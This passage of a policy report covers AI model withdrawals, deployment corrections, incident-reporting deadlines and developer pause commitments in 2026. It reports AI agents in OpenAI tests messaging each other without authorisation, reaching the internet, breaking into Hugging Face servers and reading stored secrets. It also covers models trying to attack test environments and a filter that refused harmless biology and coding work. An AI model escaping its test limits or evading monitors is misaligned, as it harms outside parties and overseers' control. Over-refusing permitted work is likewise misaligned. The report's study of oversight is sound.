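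Anthropic did not dispute that governments should have this kind of power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that on June 10, two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that presented unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. One cybersecurity researcher, quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

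Anthropic later ran the same tasks on weaker models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its claim is specific. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but the government has not published that evaluation. On the public evidence, Anthropic is probably right that the jailbreak was narrow.

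Officials may still have been right not to wait for careful testing, which took much longer than the day or so they had. If the jailbreak had been as serious as they feared, keeping Fable online for two weeks of testing would have given attackers that long to exploit it. A government that can act within a day will sometimes withdraw a model that was reasonably safe. Clear criteria and a quick appeal, neither of which Anthropic had, would make such mistakes less harmful.

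### Eighteen days to agree on a return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. By June 16, their talks with officials had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a limited group that included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, presumably because officials could vet its users one by one. They couldn't do that for Fable, which was open to the public. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable from July 1.

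Before then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocked a Fable user's request, the weaker Opus 4.8 would reply instead. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

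The stricter filter also blocked more harmless requests. Within days some users complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and restricted their coding work, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic admitted that routine coding would sometimes trigger the filter and promised to refine it.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It agreed to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick told the company he was lifting the ban because it had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

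Anthropic's plan to rate the severity of jailbreaks could matter more for future response times. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

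In June each side used a different standard. Anthropic mostly argued from the first two criteria, saying that other models could do the same things and that the jailbreak was narrow. With a shared scale, both sides would have known what to test, though officials could not have used the scale alone to determine whether Anthropic's claims were true. Anthropic also promised to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

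### Timing the stages

| Stage | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fable's launch, June 9 | Jassy's warning to officials, June 11 | About 2 days |
| Decision | Jassy's warning | Letter received, 5:21 pm on June 12 | About 1 day |
| Execution | Letter received | Both models offline, by 10 pm on June 12 | Under 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Partial return | Letter received | Mythos 5 approved for some US organisations, June 26 | 14 days |
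| End of controls | Letter received | Controls lifted, June 30 | 18 days |
| Public return | Letter received | Fable 5 available again, July 1 | 19 days |

Between three and four days passed from launch to shutdown, and switching the models off took only about a twentieth of that time. Settling the terms of return took 18 days, roughly 90 times as long as the shutdown, though that includes time spent on engineering and testing as well as negotiation. The company and the government had to agree on what counted as safe enough before the models could return, whereas the shutdown needed only one decision.

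Several things made the shutdown easy. Anthropic controlled access to both models, and customers had no copies of the weights. Fable had been public for only three days, so probably few businesses depended on it, and those that did could switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also complied immediately. A government might find it much harder to shut down a model if the company refused, or if hospitals and banks had relied on the model for a year.

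The order also let most of Anthropic's own work continue. It barred foreign staff from using the models, which could have slowed research, but American staff could lawfully continue, and it did not require the company to stop training a successor. Rozenshtein pointed out that the ban might even exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Other developers could keep selling and training their models. An official told Axios that the administration did not see the same national security risk in other models on the market. The case is therefore good evidence that a government can quickly stop one company from serving one model. It offers very little evidence about how long it would take to stop internal use or training, or to stop several companies at once.

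### Checking models before release

Officials who examine a model before its release can find a problem and decide what to do before anyone depends on the model. On June 2, ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed an executive order to encourage such examinations. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. That deadline was seven weeks away when Commerce acted against Fable.

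Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* pointed out that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because it usually gets access after those partners. The order expressly rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

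On June 26 OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, but only for a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this bad news and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked it to limit access. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended, although the arrangement was nominally voluntary and nobody had publicly ordered a delay.

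Adam Conner, a technology policy expert, argues in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this is de facto licensing, and that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. He cannot show that OpenAI agreed because of that threat, and OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step towards wider release. But Kessler came close to confirming the threat when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the executive order's path. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch.

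The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. By October 13, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions…*, Lawfare). The campaign group Protect Democracy had sued in September for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). There may be good reasons to keep a test of hacking skills secret, but the case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker, because companies and their customers can prepare for a shutdown much better if they know what would trigger one.

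The framework also leaves out open-weight models, which no order could recall. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one policy adviser said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese models.

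## What can a rollback not undo?

A rollback or withdrawal only changes what a hosted model does from then on. It can't retrieve copies of the model that have already left the company. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because customers had no copy of its weights. A rollback also can't reverse what the model has already done, or help a customer whose product stops working without it. And it can't prevent harm that a model causes before its release, as happened in July 2026, when AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) broke into another company's systems during a test at OpenAI.

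### Choosing a correction

Most faults don't require a full shutdown. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list five kinds of remedy in *Deployment corrections*, a plan for developers whose model turns out to be dangerous after release. Companies have used something like each of them since 2023.

| Correction | What the developer can do | A case that roughly fits |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block abusers, or admit only an approved list | Anthropic's return of Mythos 5 to approved organisations |
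| Limit frequency | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of users | Microsoft's daily limit on Bing chats |
| Restrict abilities or features | Filter answers, shorten the model's memory, limit its autonomy | Google's halt to Gemini's images of people |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools | xAI's halt to Grok's public replies |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, cut the power, destroy the files | Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 |

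Developers can combine these measures. An output filter suits a model that might reveal the design of a pathogen, while a cap on prompts suits one that people are using to mass-produce misinformation. In a shutdown, a developer might remove only the current model, or its predecessors too if nobody knows whether they share the fault. Earlier models may well share it, since the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 reportedly had sycophancy problems of its own.

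The plan has four stages, which the authors adapted from the way companies handle computer break-ins:

- **Preparation:** the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds that trigger a response and writes down who may order one.
- **Monitoring:** staff and software watch the model, its users and the news for signs of trouble.
- **Execution:** staff contain the harm, then repair its cause.
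- **Recovery:** the developer tests the repair, restores the service and investigates why earlier checks missed the fault.

Even a successful fix to a model may not contain the harm from what it has already produced. If someone has used the model to design a dangerous pathogen and already circulated the design, closing their account won't get it back. The developer should still stop the model from producing another such design.

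O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some corrections should trigger automatically and that several people might have the authority to order other corrections. They model this on Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

In one invented scenario, a model with internet access starts hijacking customers' requests at 1 am to get more computing power for a task. About 15% of answers are unrelated to the question, rising to 30% over the next hour. When customers mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic switch cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. The night shift finishes its analysis by 5 am. The chief executive is asleep, but the written plan lets the shift leader order a full shutdown without waiting for anyone.

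An automatic switch could also trigger late in this scenario. Only a tenth of the strange answers reach a person who can complain, because other software receives the rest. When 15% of answers are strange, complaints can cover at most 1.5% of all answers, half the 3% limit. They can reach the limit only once 30% of answers are strange, at about 3 am, and only if everyone who sees one complains.

### Why a shutdown can be slow or costly

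Developers quickly withdrew two early models: Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it.

The more customers build a model into their own software, the more harm a shutdown does. Their applications may break, and they may switch permanently to a competitor. In some industries, an interruption could kill people. A developer that has promised customers a minimum level of service is also under pressure to restart the model before finishing the repair. A cautious developer could shut down its model despite these harms while a less cautious rival kept selling one with the same dangerous ability.

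Several things can also make a shutdown slow:

- Monitoring a popular model produces far more data than people can read. If the alarm is too sensitive, staff get used to false alarms and stop treating them as urgent, and if it isn't sensitive enough they never hear about the problem.
- Partner companies and cloud providers may run their own copies, so the developer has to know where all of them are.
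- Skilled attackers, or the model itself, may avoid behaviour that sets off an alarm.
- Staff may not know the cause, and a repair can introduce new faults that take time to find.

Some failures do their damage before people can decide how to respond. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Stock exchanges have automatic circuit breakers for this reason, and nuclear power plants have automatic shutdown systems. It is harder to specify what should trigger an automatic shutdown of an AI model. A reactor's sensors measure known quantities such as temperature and pressure, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model is doing something dangerous.

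### What developers have adopted

O'Brien and colleagues made four main recommendations. Developers should keep control of access to their models, maintain a team with a written response plan, and agree with customers in advance that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model. They should also work with rivals and regulators on a common approach. Developers have since adopted much of this, though not necessarily because of the paper.

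OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally control access to their leading models. Fable now passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, which is the kind of fallback the paper recommended. Anthropic's promise to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and its work with other companies on a severity scale also fit the paper's plan. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and began strengthening it after the July incident, with clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

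California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their systems for responding to incidents, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law doesn't require them to be able to switch a model off. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a kill switch, but the governor vetoed it, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

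Developers seem to have made less progress on preparing customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 without a notice period, even though the change was planned. The paper also suggested a shared insurance pool, like those that shipowners use, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. This would address the fear of losing money to less cautious rivals, but no frontier developer has announced such a pool.

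### Copies that a shutdown does not reach

When a developer switches off a hosted model, customers can no longer use it and the chips are free for other work, but the model's weights stay in storage. The developer usually has good reason to keep them, since engineers need the model to find out what went wrong, but anyone with access to the weights can load it again.

Stopping internal use therefore takes separate steps. The June order against Anthropic, for example, did not stop internal use by American staff. A company has to end its own staff's access, halt any agents still running on the model and find the copies research teams have made for experiments. If it has trained a newer model partly on the old one's answers, it also has to check whether the newer one has picked up the fault.

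Copies of a model outside the company are much harder to restrict. O'Brien and colleagues excluded models such as Llama-2 and BLOOM from their plan because their developers had published the weights, which makes restrictions largely unenforceable. A developer can delete its download page, but it often doesn't know who already has the files. People can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards and then share the altered versions.

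A developer cannot recall model weights that other people have already downloaded. A team at Microsoft published the weights of the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024, then took them down about a day later because it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Microsoft acted faster than most companies that reversed a change to a hosted model, but other people had already downloaded the files and soon put copies back online.

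A recall of open weights could still be partly effective if cloud companies helped. They own the big clusters of chips that run most large-scale AI use, so they could refuse to host a recalled model and help trace who was running it. This would make the model harder to serve to millions of people, but it would do little to stop a small group with its own chips. A small group is enough for some dangers, such as using the model to help make a biological weapon.

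Stolen weights raise the same problem, except that the thief also has a reason to hide. Changing passwords after the theft protects the next model but not the stolen one. The developer can stop the theft only before the copying finishes, which could be long before anyone notices. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues also raised the possibility, then hypothetical, that a model might copy its own weights to outside computers. They suggested that developers consider an automatic response to irreversible events of this sort.

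### Actions already taken and customers left behind

A rollback also can't undo what an agent has already done in other systems. Suppose a company's accounting agent develops a fault and pays some invoices twice. The developer can prevent more wrong payments by rolling the agent back at noon, but someone still has to find each one made that morning and ask for the money back. If the agent also emailed confidential salary records to a supplier, anyone who read them will still know what they said after the email is deleted.

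The clean-up after a rollback grows with the number of systems the agent could reach. An agent that has written software may have left programs elsewhere that keep running after the model stops. Undoing the agent's work requires a record of what it did, and a faulty agent may have kept a poor one.

Customers who depended on the model also lose something that worked. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers contact safety-critical customers first and move them to an earlier model, conventional software or human staff. An earlier model isn't always an adequate substitute. If a hospital's software sends 300-page patient histories to a model and the previous version can read only 100 pages, the rollback breaks the hospital's system even though the older model is working normally.

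### Harm before release: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when agents running on them broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that the company had never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, played a smaller part, but the research model had no public deployment to roll back.

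The trouble began two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. On May 26 an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security problems didn't know how significant the behaviour was.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage in a service that the tests relied on. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the service by July 8 and resumed the tests. The agents regained internet access that day because the team had restored the service without dealing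 with the agents' behaviour.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the first sign |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised message | May 12 | 0 |
| Internal team sees warning signs | Late May | About 14 |
| Alert, after which the test continues | June 27 | 46 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 10–13 | 59–62 |
| Hugging Face discloses a breach | July 16 | 65 |
| OpenAI detects unusual activity and starts stopping test runs | July 19 | 68 |
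| OpenAI discloses its role | July 21 | 70 |

OpenAI took at least nine days to respond, counting from the break-in, or at least 68 counting from the first unauthorised message. Much of the damage at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's security staff started stopping the runs on July 19, the same day they recognised the danger.

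By then, stopping the agents could not undo what they had done. They had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some private test data had ended up in a public dataset. The agents had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and could change the secrets, but neither step could reverse the exposure of private information.

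OpenAI found out what its agents had done when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some logins and learned that the company had already done so, because someone had stolen them and used them in an attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had therefore noticed the intrusion and begun to contain it before OpenAI understood that its own models were responsible.

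This failure went beyond detection. People at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, but what they knew didn't reach the people who needed it. Others saw warning signs on June 27 and let the test go on. Months before the incident, two employees had warned top executives by email that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which republished a New York Times investigation.

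The two employees said that no extra safeguards followed, according to a Chinese summary of the investigation by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns. As reported, the emails were about weak monitoring in general and did not predict this particular attack, but they did identify the right weakness. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests.

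OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, since the company improved its monitors after studying the behaviour they had to catch. But even a day's warning would probably have been enough to prevent the break-in if staff had acted on it.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default that applied on June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen without a human decision, which would save the 30 minutes but let more false alarms interrupt expensive work.

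OpenAI's safeguards were not uniquely bad. Sabin notes that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### How reporting deadlines compare

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident presents an imminent threat, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have.

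The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

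The table applies these limits to the Hugging Face incident from two possible starting points. It compares only speeds, and some of the rules may not have legally applied.

| Limit | If the clock started with the June 27 alert | If it started with detection on July 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (SB 53, imminent threat) | June 28 | July 20 |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | June 30 | July 22 |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | July 2 | July 24 |
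| 15 days (SB 53, other incidents) | July 12 | August 3 |

Counting from July 19, even the shortest reporting deadline falls a week after the break-in ended. OpenAI told the public on July 21, well before most of these deadlines but still too late to protect Hugging Face. If OpenAI had recognised the June 27 alert as a reportable incident, every deadline except California's ordinary 15-day one would have required a report to officials at least a week before the break-in began on July 10. The 15-day deadline would have fallen in the middle of the break-in.

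A shorter reporting deadline therefore helps only if the developer understands early that it has something to report. It could do some harm if engineers spend the first hours of an emergency writing to regulators. Reports are more useful for warning other developers, who may be running similar tests on similar models. For that purpose, the difference between a three-day and a 15-day deadline could matter a great deal.

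The incident might also have fallen outside the rules. SB 53 covers model behaviour that causes or materially risks outcomes such as death or serious injury, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. More broadly, the law addresses catastrophes that would kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model behind most of the intrusion, presumably because OpenAI never put it on the market.

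California does have one requirement for models that stay inside the company. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The OpenAI episode lasted 70 days from the first unauthorised message to the public disclosure, so it could have started and ended between two of these assessments.

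## Has any developer held back or stopped a model on its own?

Developers have held back models several times without a government order, but have usually kept using them themselves. The main exception came in summer 2026, when OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer, because it thought it needed better security and monitoring first. It acted partly under its frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous abilities require which safeguards, and when the company would stop.

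### How a framework is meant to stop a model

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Several had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write theirs.

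A framework starts with a threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. The company then evaluates its models for that ability, typically during training, before release and afterwards. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the weights or filters that block dangerous requests. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to stop until they are.

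OpenAI has two thresholds for each type of danger. A model that reaches "High" would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" would create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards even to continue developing it. In hacking, for example, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

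The company itself sets the threshold, runs the evaluation and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of staff advises on these decisions, but the leadership can reject its advice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. This makes it riskier to break a commitment, but a company can still change its framework first.

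Evaluations can also stop working as models improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer picked up increases in ability. If two models get full marks on a hacking test, the test can't show that the second is more dangerous. The company then has to rely on expert judgement, or act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

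### What three leading companies promise

In December 2025 METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, and Magic and Nvidia only for halting development. METR's March 2025 edition counted eight frameworks with deployment conditions and seven with development conditions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both in each edition, but Anthropic has since changed its policy.

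| Company | What would make it stop | How rivals affect the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No automatic pause since February 2026; it would delay development if it was ahead and saw a significant risk of catastrophe | The delay applies only if Anthropic is leading |
| OpenAI | Missing safeguards block release at High and further development at Critical | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
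| Google DeepMind | It has conditions for halting both deployment and development | Its February 2025 version made adoption partly dependent on whether others adopted similar rules |

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

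Such an exception is defensible, because if anyone can already get a dangerous ability from one company, the others protect few people by withholding it. But the exception also lets the least careful company lower everyone's standards, since each company that relaxes its rules gives the next one a reason to do the same.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI had about 16 months to do so before it needed a response.

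### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated September 19, 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with increasingly strict safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The original policy described this requirement as implicit, but a passage quoted by PC Gamer shows that it covered training as well as release.

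Anthropic kept the commitment for 29 months and dropped it on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. It said the AI industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In a press statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that commitments to act alone no longer made sense in these conditions, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026).

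In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish safety plans and to report on its models' risks every three to six months. TIME reported that Anthropic would also delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under that rule, Anthropic could judge a model very dangerous and still continue developing it because a rival was equally advanced. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

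Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Many came to expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

The criticism continued on November 18, 2026, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pause commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

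Anthropic's argument is strongest when its rivals are close behind and careless, since a pause would then give them the lead. The critics' best reply is that competition was always likely to become intense, so a promise that lapses under competition is little use. Anthropic never announced a pause under the old policy, so nobody knows how much keeping the promise would have set it back. Six months later, OpenAI stopped some of its training on its own and still released its next model within weeks. That suggests a leading company can make a short, partial pause without falling far behind, but a six-month pause might set it back much more.

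### Delayed and restricted releases

Companies have delayed releases for safety reasons since at least 2019, when OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too risky to release to the public. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text, according to The Blaze. GPT-2 was very weak by today's standards.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could not rule it out. It launched the model on the day it activated the safeguards and announced no pause in training or internal use, though people sometimes describe the decision as restraint. Anthropic could follow its safety framework without a halt because the safeguards were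 ready in time.

OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model in the summer of 2025. On June 10, Altman said it would not come out that month because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time, according to *OpenAI’s open model is delayed* (Zeff, 2025). On July 11, he delayed it again for more safety tests and pointed out that OpenAI could not take back the weights once they were out. The model came out on August 5. OpenAI held back only the release, for about eight weeks in total, and only the last 25 days were for safety.

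Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April 2026 lasted longer. Only the organisations in Project Glasswing, including Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, could use the early version, and the public waited about two months for Fable 5. Unlike the withdrawal in June, this restriction was Anthropic's own choice, and the company kept using Mythos internally.

### OpenAI's partial pause in summer 2026

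OpenAI began to slow down in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a safer way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time it attacked its own research systems to find weak points and extended its monitoring to more training runs, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, whose models had also got into real systems during tests, paused some evaluations.

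In early August, OpenAI found a second reason to slow down when a few days of tests showed that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, was much better at hacking than earlier models. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

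OpenAI then tested Astra more thoroughly, and the model scored 100% on a test of whether it could write attacks that exploit known flaws. Astra might have read about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it build an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

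On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that confirmation before restricting work on the model, the restrictions would have come 25 days later. A rule that applies when a company "cannot rule out" a danger therefore lets the company act much sooner, though it will sometimes stop work on a model that turns out to be harmless.

OpenAI lifted the restrictions in stages. On August 18 it still had many Astra jobs paused and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It restarted that run on August 28 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had held the large run back for at least 10 days, or almost six weeks if the delay began when it detected the Hugging Face incident on July 19. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs in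 September.

This was a real but narrow pause in development. OpenAI stopped specified training for a time but continued smaller runs, let some Astra training carry on under the new rules, and moved safety research to the secure systems first so that research could resume sooner. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were taking precautions but "neither is stopping".

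The framework probably caused only part of the pause. Fortune (2026) reports that it had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold while the company worked out further safeguards. That commitment explains the restrictions on Astra. The two-week training pause followed the break-in, which would have been a good reason to stop even if Astra had been poor at hacking. But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

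Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's safety tests. It refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with Sol's 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment, with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from the delay, because OpenAI also credits long-running alignment projects.

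OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, and said that the wider security work had been very expensive and had delayed its research. It later said that pausing had also hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example, saying on August 14 that the safeguards described in its risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. That may be true of its own models, but in the same report it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

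Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's decision a positive sign and said companies should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. But Anthony Aguirre, who runs the campaign group Future of Life Institute, said keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

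OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the same time. It had some good reasons, since most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. But this was the framework's first serious test, and a company that can change its rules during such a test can also weaken them when they become inconvenient.

### What keeps running inside the company

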